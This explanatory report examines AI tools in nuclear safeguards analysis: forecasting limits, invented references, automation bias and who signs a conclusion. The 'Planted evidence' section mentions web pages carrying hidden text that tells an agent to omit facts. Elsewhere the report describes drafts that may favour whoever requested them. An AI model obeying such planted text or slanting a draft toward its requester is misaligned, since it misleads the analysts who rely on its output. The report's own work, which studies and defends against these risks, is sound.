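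Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July result in *Not So Fast*, arguing that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. The September cup partly answers this objection, because people and AI competed on the same questions at the same time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different objection about the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets. The forecasters received the current market price, and by 11 August 442 of them had scored worse than that price, while none had clearly beaten it. A system can therefore look skilled by staying close to the market price, but no market sets a price on whether a state has a hidden enrichment plant.

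### Why hidden breaches are different

Governments have begun to buy these forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government. The results support using them for events that soon become public, such as whether a state will answer a request for clarification on time. If a state is hiding a breach, the answer may never become known, so it may be impossible to score the forecast.

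Average scores are also a poor measure of how well a program predicts rare events. In the earlier example, two of 1,000 sites are in breach. A program that always answered "no breach" would have a Brier score of 0.002. An excellent program that gave a 50 per cent chance of breach to each of those two sites and 0.2 per cent to every other site would score about 0.0005. That difference of 0.0015 is less than a tenth of the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025, even though the first program is useless and the second would be extremely valuable.

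*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, predicted no escalation in any of 120 armed conflict forecasts for Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. It was right 115 times but missed all five real escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model, given eleven numbers about the preceding period but not the country's name, caught all five and raised 17 false alarms. Newer models may do better, but an inspectorate would have to count their misses to find out.

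Testing a model on famous old cases does not solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting tests on settled questions because the answers often leak into them. If an agency gave a model the 2002 file on Iraq's aluminium tubes, the inquiries' findings would probably already be in its training data.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) limited this problem by testing models, without access to news, on questions settled after their training data ended. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while a constant forecast at the average rate scored about 0.216. Only 34 of about 1,500 questions concerned geopolitics. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the later Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. With so few questions, much of that difference could be luck, so it is a poor basis for choosing between the two.

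Compliance work also depends on "what if" questions, such as whether a public accusation would make a state more or less likely to admit inspectors. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that specialists still rate it below top superforecasters on them.

### Invented sources

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. The models made up a paper in 55.4 per cent of responses. The five models released in 2026 did so in 35.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2 per cent, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. Models that named a real paper often listed the wrong co-authors.

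Web search reduces the problem of invented references but does not eliminate it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems, most of them from 2025. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. Research agents did worse than models that ran a simple search. One Google agent cited 113 addresses per question, about 15 of which were probably invented.

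An inspectorate may want to run a model on a closed network to protect confidential files, but the model then cannot search the web. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of four openly available models without internet access. The share of references that were fake rose in some pairs and fell in others, but the newer models cited so much more that users saw more fake references per answer in every pair. The paper suggests this happens because developers train newer models to cite sources while searching, and the models keep producing citations when they cannot search.

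Expert readers do not reliably notice invented references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a scan that found 50 submissions to an AI conference with at least one invented reference that the peer reviewers had not flagged.

### Real sources that do not support the sentence

A reference can be genuine and still fail to support the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences from each stage of three open-source research systems with the material that stage had received. A sentence counted as having a mistake if the material did not support it, or if its references were missing or incomplete. The table gives the share of sentences with a mistake.

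| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying extracts from a document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising what a search returned | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

In the second row, AI-Q merged all the documents from a search into one summary, while the other two systems summarised each document separately. Some of the variation comes from the models, since TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout. An inspectorate can still ask for one summary per document and have an analyst combine them.

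In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors that reached the final report. About three in ten of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were faulty references. A faulty reference for a true statement is easier to fix than an unsupported claim, but a reader has to open the source to tell which one it is.

### Tone, leaning and false agreement

A model's careful wording is a poor guide to whether its references are sound. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references on each of 1,000 papers, without web access. They matched 78.3 per cent of the references to real publications when the model used little reasoning and 84.8 per cent when it used more. More reasoning also made the model's summaries of its own reasoning more cautious,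 but at either setting, more cautious summaries did not consistently come with better references.

The probabilities that language models state have a similar weakness. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) notes that they are often overconfident. Researchers can correct this when they know the outcomes. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), such a correction cut the models' error by an average of 17 per cent on events in Nigeria and 27 per cent in Cameroon. An inspectorate has too few confirmed breaches to make the same correction.

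A draft may also favour the person who requested it, though the evidence for this is less direct. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave models 151 policy scenarios, including 25 on arms control and 25 on non-proliferation, and found that different models made different choices. In the scenarios on nuclear escalation, how often a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons depended on which state it was advising and, for some models, on how the question was framed. Analysts in two rival ministries might therefore get different drafts from the same evidence.

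Asking several models is a weak remedy because they tend to make the same errors. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports that four models from rival companies all picked the same result in 92 per cent of the tournament's 104 matches. Some of that agreement is natural, since many matches have an obvious favourite. But Li and colleagues found that models tended to do badly on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.62 between their errors. Several runs of one model are even less independent. Metaculus found that combining its best few bots helped slightly, while including all 173 made the forecast clearly worse.

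### Planted evidence

A state can also plant false material for the software to find. It might set up a website for a fake supplier, place the same story in a dozen small news outlets or publish a fabricated satellite image. An agent that collects everything on a topic would collect these too, and a draft that cites all twelve outlets would look well supported. A page can even contain hidden text that instructs an agent to leave out certain facts. The IAEA's workshop report warns that generative AI allows disinformation on an unprecedented scale, in images, video, audio and text, and that agents bring new security risks.

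A forger may be trying to incriminate a rival or to make their own activity look innocent. Forgers can now use software to avoid the kind of mistakes that exposed the Niger documents, so the analyst has to establish who first published the item and when, and whether anyone with no stake in the matter has a copy.

The IAEA already has this difficulty with intelligence that governments share in confidence. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, says that the agency cannot independently verify such material. It can use the material to ask questions but needs other evidence before taking further action. The same rule would suit anything of unknown origin that an agent finds.

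### Checking a draft claim by claim

Before running the model, the analyst saves the exact question, the model's version, the date and a list of the files and websites the model can reach, and later adds the full answer. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a one-sided draft came from one-sided evidence or a one-sided question.

The analyst then divides the draft into single claims and links each to a specific passage, since a link to a 200-page report is of little help. Software can remove dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1 per cent. A smaller model with the same tool kept proposing addresses that the tool had rejected. The tool does not check whether a working page supports the claim.

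A person has to open the source to find out whether it supports a claim in the draft. Another model can suggest where to look, but the automatic checker that Hirsch and colleagues built matched the human verdict on only 76 per cent of 50 sentences. As with camera footage, checking a random sample can show that a draft contains errors but may well miss a particular one. The analyst should therefore check every claim that would change the judgement if it were wrong, and sample the rest. For a translated document, someone who reads the original language should check the original wording of the key terms.

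Next the analyst marks each sentence as fact or inference. The analyst then cites a source that states each fact, lists the facts each inference rests on, and chooses the likelihood of each inference rather than leaving that to the model.

Finally, the analyst asks the opposite question in a new session, so that the first answer cannot influence the second. It is better to ask for documents than for an opinion, because a person can open and check a document that the first search missed. Researchers told Astral Codex Ten that telling a forecasting AI to adopt a particular outlook only raises its estimates on every related question, without working out what the outlook implies.

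### One paragraph, checked

Suppose that Calder, the invented state, has a safeguards agreement, and that an inspectorate is interested in a new building in the town of Port Ansel. A research agent produces this paragraph, with a link after each sentence:

> Calder is very likely building an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Port Ansel. Engineers at the town's technical institute published a study of centrifuge rotors in March. A company owned by the institute imported 40 vacuum pumps last year. Calder's declaration lists no nuclear activity in the town. A satellite image published in June shows a new hall with a large power supply. Three separate analyses support this conclusion.

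All the links work. The analyst opens them and finds the following.

| Claim | What the source shows | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A study of centrifuge rotors | The study is about separating cream from milk, and Calder's language has one word for both machines | A real source that does not support the claim |
| The institute's company imported pumps | The import record is genuine, but the institute owns a different company with the same name | Two companies treated as one |
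| No declared nuclear activity | The declaration says this | True, but expected whether or not there is a plant |
| A hall with a large power supply | The image is on a news site that is three weeks old, with no date, coordinates or satellite operator | Unknown origin, possibly planted |
| Three separate analyses | The agent ran the same model three times on the same documents | One opinion counted three times |

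Nothing is left to justify "very likely". The saved record also shows that the analyst asked for "the evidence that Calder is building an enrichment plant at Port Ansel", so the agent looked only for evidence supporting that claim.

In a new session, the analyst asks for documents on civilian uses of the hall. The agent finds a dairy cooperative's 2024 invitation to build a milk powder factory in Port Ansel. Such factories use vacuum pumps to evaporate milk at low temperatures. The invitation could be a planted cover story, but a public web archive saved the page in 2024, before anyone had asked about the town. The second answer also contains an error. It says the cooperative moved into the hall in January, but the linked page does not mention this, so the analyst deletes the sentence.

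The analyst orders a new image from a commercial satellite company. It shows the hall, with an ordinary power line. The paragraph now reads:

> A company in Port Ansel imported 40 vacuum pumps last year. The town has a new hall with an ordinary power supply. In 2024 a dairy cooperative invited bids for a milk powder factory there, which would need such pumps. The hall is probably that factory, although no inspector has visited it. Nothing found so far makes undeclared enrichment more likely in Port Ansel than in any other industrial town in Calder.

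The first three sentences state facts that a reader can check, and the last two give the analyst's inferences. The analyst leaves the June image out of the evaluation but asks colleagues to find out who published it, because someone may have wanted the inspectorate to accuse Calder.

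## Keeping the analyst's judgement independent of the software

The analyst who checked the paragraph about Port Ansel opened every link and ordered a new satellite image. An analyst who receives forty such paragraphs a week, most of them sound, is unlikely to check each one as carefully. If people approve whatever the software produces, a rule requiring human approval adds no judgement. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly in medicine, and have tested some ways to prevent it.

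### Wrong alarms and missing alarms

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An analyst makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong result, such as a label that calls an earthquake an explosion, and an error of omission by overlooking something because the software did not flag it. A human reviewer can reject a false alarm, but if a camera model fails to flag the clip in which a fuel cask leaves the store, the reviewer has no result to accept or reject.

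Experienced professionals make errors of commission, following software's advice when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with AI suggestions. They were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 to 45 per cent when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without help. It also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check. This is a concern for compliance work, where checking may require a new satellite image or an inspection.

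When software marks places to look, the places it misses can be a greater danger than the ones it marks wrongly. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study in which radiologists coped well with false marks on mammograms but were more at risk of missing a cancer when the AI wrongly marked nothing, because a clean result can make a radiologist search less. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that nuclear safety reviewers may likewise take the absence of a prompt as evidence that all is well, when the software may simply be unable to detect the problem.

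There is much less research on safeguards analysts. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States examined how people and algorithms perform together in visual searches modelled on safeguards work (*Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, 2021). Inspectorates therefore have to take most of their evidence from other professions.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

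*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a security task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants learned to look at the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail, and practised five times with feedback. Then they judged ten more aircraft, partly hidden, in seven or ten seconds each.

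After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to trust AI more once they have some familiarity with it, then become more selective when they know it well. Those who had done well during practice also changed their answers less. Half the advice was correct and sensible to follow, so these figures measure deference more than error.

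Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following wrong AI advice and the comparison group 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age and sex. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

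The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Training may explain this, but the cadets were volunteers, were more likely to study science or engineering, and took the test three years after the public did. An inspectorate can easily apply this finding by giving analysts the software's error rates for the kind of case they are assessing.

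Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That probably overstates their distrust, because, judging by the number of rounds, the figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. Too little trust can still be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

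The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always had an aircraft in front of them and gave an answer before receiving any advice. Its results therefore apply to an analyst reviewing an alarm, but not to one deciding whether to search footage that triggered no alarm.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, so that scores from different tasks can be compared.

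| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI thus helped people, but on average people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 2026 figure in the bottom row uses only 171 of the analysis's 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers, so some entries may be wrong. Because the two analyses agree, the general pattern is more credible than either figure.

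The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, where people were better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In the same experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the software.

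Newer experiments with language models also find benefits mixed with harm. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76 per cent and the rest scored 74, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unassisted doctors. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a question, read an AI's analysis and then revised their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but all but one of the models also did appreciable harm. The most common pattern, in 59 per cent of the cases the researchers classified, was deference to the AI as an authority.

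An inspectorate that has ruled out letting software reach conclusions may care most about the top row of the table, because its alternative is an analyst working alone. The bottom row also matters for narrower tasks. If software counts bombers more accurately than people do, letting an analyst overrule any count may make the total less accurate, and the analyst would be more useful checking samples and mismatches. The inspectorate can find out whether this is so only by testing analysts alone, software alone and both together on cases with known answers.

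In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This fits the division of work at the International Data Centre, where software forms events and analysts search for the ones it missed. But the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the better results, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Drafts, deadlines and rare errors

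People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested whether this effect depends on when people see the figure. Participants saw a figure either before or after the background information, then made an estimate. Those who saw the figure first moved, on average, 51 per cent of the way from it towards the true value, while those who saw it afterwards moved 68 per cent. An analyst who reads "very likely" in a draft before reading the evidence is in the same position as the participants who saw the figure first.

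Experts who form their own view before seeing the software's still move towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, so a pathologist who began at 40 per cent and saw 80 would typically have ended near 60. Moving halfway is reasonable if both estimates are equally reliable and were reached independently, but it is a mistake if the software has misread the sample. Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI.

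Workload had a similar effect on professional financial analysts. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied some 47,000 pairs of reports and companies from before and after the data provider FactSet added an AI system to its platform in December 2023. After the change, reports that cited FactSet used 26 per cent more sources and covered 24 per cent more topics than before, relative to other reports, and came out sooner. Their earnings forecasts became less accurate compared with those of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day.

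A statistical program that used the same information did not get worse, so the analysts probably had good material but too little time to digest it. Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether its author had used the AI. Their finding is still the closest parallel to a country evaluation, in which a person must turn a growing pile of documents into a judgement.

The rarity of breaches adds to the difficulty. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored sites, nearly all the alarms were false and the sites without alarms hardly ever contained a breach, so an analyst would get used to dismissing alarms and to finding nothing. More accurate software does not necessarily help people stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

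### Loss of skill

An analyst who relies on software for years may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI detection in late 2021. The centres then used AI on some dates and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced.

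The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the patients differed between the two periods. Those in the later period were slightly younger, though a larger share were men, who have more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

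A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards, and after adjustment the last figure was no different from the first. The data for the experienced doctors are consistent with a small decline, but hardly with one as large as in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

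*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, also calls that study's results reassuring. On this evidence, a loss of skill is possible but not established. None of the evidence covers a reviewer who has spent ten years watching only the clips marked by software. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution" yet for preventing skill loss.

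### When oversight excuses a poor tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty program because a person will check it, then avoid responsibility when the program causes harm. An inspectorate might likewise buy camera software with an unknown miss rate on the grounds that inspectors review its alarms, although reviewing alarms would never reveal the events the software missed.

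The experiments support much of this. Requiring only that somebody approve each result is weak protection. Even the radiologists who accepted wrong grades had far more training than most reviewers. But people do catch errors under some conditions, and they add most when they are better at the task than the software. The cadets, who had practised and took account of the adviser's testing, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which guided reflection made people rely less on wrong advice and decide more accurately.

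Oversight needs testing like any other part of the system. Green wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. For an inspectorate, this would mean having reviewers use the software on old cases and counting the errors that get through. Whoever maintains the software should also receive every rejected alarm as a fault report. Otherwise analysts will go on correcting the same mistake for years, and the corrected results will make the tool look better than it is.

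### Procedures and their costs

The most direct protection is for analysts to write down their own judgement before they see the software's. This did not stop the pathologists from moving towards the AI's judgements, but it records how far each person moved, and an inspectorate can later check whether such changes improved the result. It takes nearly as long as working without the software, so it suits cases that could lead to an accusation better than routine ones. Some analysts will also stick to their first answer even when given good advice.

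If analysts review only cases that raised an alarm, they know the software flagged each case before they read its output. Supervisors can hide which cases were flagged by mixing in cases that raised no alarm. If these make up half the cases, the workload doubles, but some of the extra work also serves as a search for cases the software missed.

Software can show the evidence before its conclusion. An analyst would see the waveform, the site's earlier earthquakes and the stations that recorded nothing, and only then the label "probably an explosion". In an experiment with 290 people, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared a design that recommended an answer with one that helped users test hypotheses. Accuracy was the same, but recommendations made people accept weaker evidence as sufficient, which an average accuracy score would not have shown. Experts were as susceptible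 as novices.

Showing evidence first costs time, and it does not make the analyst fully independent, because the software still chooses which evidence to show.

A stronger measure is to have one analyst work without the tool. Comparing the two sets of results also gives a rough estimate of how many events both missed. Suppose the software finds 40 real cask movements in a month of footage and an analyst working separately finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The analyst found 24 of the software's 40, or 60 per cent. If the analyst also found 60 per cent of all movements, there were 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. Together they found 46, which leaves about four that neither found.

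The estimate assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. Both will miss a movement that the operator has hidden from the camera, so the true number of misses may be higher. Colleagues who discuss a case informally also lose their independence. The arrangement requires a second salary, which most inspectorates could afford only for a sample of routine footage and for the most serious cases.

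Review forms affect judgement too. If analysts have to give a reason for rejecting a result but can accept one with a click, accepting becomes the easy choice, especially late in the day. The form should require a reason either way, including a fact from the original record that does not appear in the software's output. This adds a few minutes to each case. Analysts in a hurry will paste in stock phrases, so a supervisor has to read some of the answers.

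The software's explanations are a poor substitute for the analyst's own reasons. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, but the 2026 analysis found that people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Analysts still have to check a language model's sources themselves.

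Manual practice is the obvious precaution against losing skills, though nobody has shown how much is enough. Reviewers could watch one day's footage in ten without the software. The software can process the same footage afterwards to avoid a higher risk of misses on those days, and comparing the results will show what each missed. An inspectorate can use these comparisons, as well as seeded tests, to measure its reviewers' skills over time. Practice takes about a tenth of the reviewers' time, or more if the footage is much longer than the clips the software would have marked.

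### A limit on the caseload

These procedures take time, and the number of alarms determines how much time the analyst has for each one. An analyst who has six hours a day for reviewing can check 36 alarms if a proper check takes ten minutes: two to open the original record, three to compare it with the site's history, three to write a judgement with a reason, and two to read the software's result and settle any difference.

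The next table applies this to the 1,000 sites with two breaches, using three of the earlier threshold settings. It assumes that the inspectorate has one day to deal with the alarms, that analysts pick them at random, and that alarms beyond their capacity get no proper check.

| Breaches the software flags | Alarms | Minutes per alarm, one analyst | Breaches flagged and properly checked, one analyst | Two analysts | Five analysts |
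|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 169 | 2 | 21% | 42% | 99% |
| 95% | 52 | 7 | 66% | 95% | 95% |
| 80% | 9 | 40 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The most sensitive setting gives the best result with five analysts, but the worst with one, because a single analyst can't properly check 133 of the alarms and a real one is likely to be among them. An inspectorate that buys more sensitive software without hiring more reviewers can therefore catch fewer breaches than before.

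Spreading the time evenly would not solve the problem. Two minutes per alarm is only enough to open the record, so the analyst will base the decision on the software's label or on the knowledge that nearly all alarms are false.

One analyst would do better to review the 36 alarms with the highest scores, which would include about 93 per cent of breaches under the same assumptions as the earlier threshold table. But nobody would then see the rest, and a state that learns how the scores work will try to stay just below the cut-off. Replacing a few of the 36 with random picks from the rest would make that riskier for the state, though it would slightly lower the expected detection rate.

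Limiting the caseload also creates a backlog. The test-ban analysts will have two days for their bulletin once the treaty is in force, so they cannot let events wait. Managers have to choose between hiring reviewers, raising the threshold and accepting shorter checks. They should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to a tired analyst. An alarm that nobody had time to check should go into the file as "not reviewed", because recording "no breach found" would turn a missed check into evidence in the state's favour.

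## Signing, recording and testing a conclusion

An inspectorate that marks an alarm "not reviewed" admits that nobody has judged it. If somebody has judged it, the file should name that person, so that a minister who doubts the conclusion or a state that disputes it can find out how the inspectorate reached it. A name alone is not much use, because people can sign a conclusion without understanding it or feeling free to object.

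### What a signature requires

Martin's *AI and expertise*, an essay in a CIA journal, describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate. They cannot watch a foreign missile site themselves, so they ask an intelligence service to watch it and interpret what it sees. An analyst who passes part of that work to software still has to answer for the result. Holding the analyst responsible is fair only if the analyst knows the evidence, has enough time and can refuse to sign without reprisal.

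In the Port Ansel case, the analyst knew the evidence because they had opened the centrifuge study and found that it was about cream. Someone who had read only the agent's draft could not have defended the claim or corrected it. In a few minutes, a supervisor can test whether an analyst knows the evidence by taking the draft away and asking which facts the conclusion depends on and what would change it.

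The time an analyst has for each alarm is easier to measure. If it is only two minutes, the analyst's signature shows little more than that they were on duty.

An analyst can refuse to sign a conclusion, in which case it cannot go out in the analyst's name. A manager may have good reasons to issue it anyway, but should then sign it personally and attach the analyst's objection.

Protection is the hardest of these to provide. The WMD Commission found that CIA analysts who pressed for a reassessment of the Iraq judgements had to leave their unit. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American intelligence staff are now learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances to keep quiet. A rule against retaliation helps with open punishment, but not when a manager quietly gives the next promotion to someone else. An inspectorate can at least let analysts register objections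 with an office outside their manager's control, and check some years later what became of those who did so.

### Who takes the blame

Without those conditions, a signature can do harm. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the person nearest the failure can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its designers. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, although a light on their control panel had led them to think that a stuck-open valve was closed.

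In an inspectorate, a junior reviewer is likely to be blamed for a failure they had little control over. Senior staff buy the camera software, choose its threshold and set the caseload. The reviewer clicks "accept" several hundred times a month and eventually accepts an incorrect result that leads to a false accusation. An inquiry then finds the reviewer's name on the file and a rule allowing reviewers to reject any result.

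A case from spring 2026 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) repeats CNN's account, which relied on four anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report. Military aircraft were already in the air when the operation stopped.

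If this account is right, the analyst failed to check a claim that could have started a fight between two nuclear powers. But other people planned an armed boarding based on the report, and intelligence experts told CNN that the government has no single set of standards for verifying the output of such tools. Dismissing the analyst would leave the next one using the same chatbot without a common standard for checking its output.

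One remedy is to have each person sign for what they controlled. The analyst signs for the judgement, the manager for the time allowed, and the official who approved the software for its version and known error rates. But people who see several signatures may assume that somebody else did the checking, so each signature should cover one stated claim, such as "I opened every source cited in paragraphs 2 to 5".

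### The file behind a conclusion

The file should start with a copy of each item the analyst relied on, with its origin and collection date, because web pages change and operators replace images. It also needs the software's name, version and settings, including the alarm threshold, and the saved question and answer if the analyst used a language model. Copyright and data protection laws may limit what an inspectorate can keep.

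The analyst's reasons come next, in the analyst's own words. Three sentences may be enough if they cover the deciding facts, the best rival explanation and why the analyst rejected it. An analyst who uses AI to tidy the prose should keep the original notes. In the ship case, readers could not have told from the finished report whether anybody had thought about the cargo.

The analyst then states a likelihood and a confidence level, in wording like that of ICD 203, and adds the limits of the evidence. For Port Ansel, one limit is that no inspector has visited the hall. When the seismic bulletin lists no event at a site on a given night, one limit is the network's detection threshold there.

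Dissents should appear on the same page as the conclusion. Readers of the 2002 estimate on Iraq could easily miss that the government's nuclear experts disagreed about the aluminium tubes. Analysts' notes can also be missed in military targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators of an American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children, found that an analyst's note had gone unseen and that computer systems did not exchange data.

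A practical rule is that anyone who shortens a summary must keep any dissent or get the dissenter's consent to drop it. This matters more when software writes the summaries, since it may omit minority views as minor details. Ministers may ignore dissents if there are too many, so dissenters should each state in a sentence or two what they dispute and what evidence would settle it.

#### Peer review at the IAEA

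The IAEA routinely uses group review. A State Evaluation Group for each state under safeguards brings together inspectors who know the state and specialists in fields such as satellite images, open sources and nuclear technology. The group reports its findings in a State Evaluation Report. A committee within the safeguards department reviews the group's work before the agency reaches its conclusion.

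Such a group can catch errors that one analyst would miss. An inspector who has driven through Port Ansel may already know about the dairy cooperative, which an image specialist in Vienna would have to discover. But colleagues who have studied the same state for years may also share a mistaken assumption, as American analysts did about Iraq. A reviewer from another state's group is less likely to share it. That reviewer should read the evidence and write down a view before seeing the group's. This takes days, and the reviewer also has their own state to evaluate. The agency keeps its evaluation reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often review changes them.

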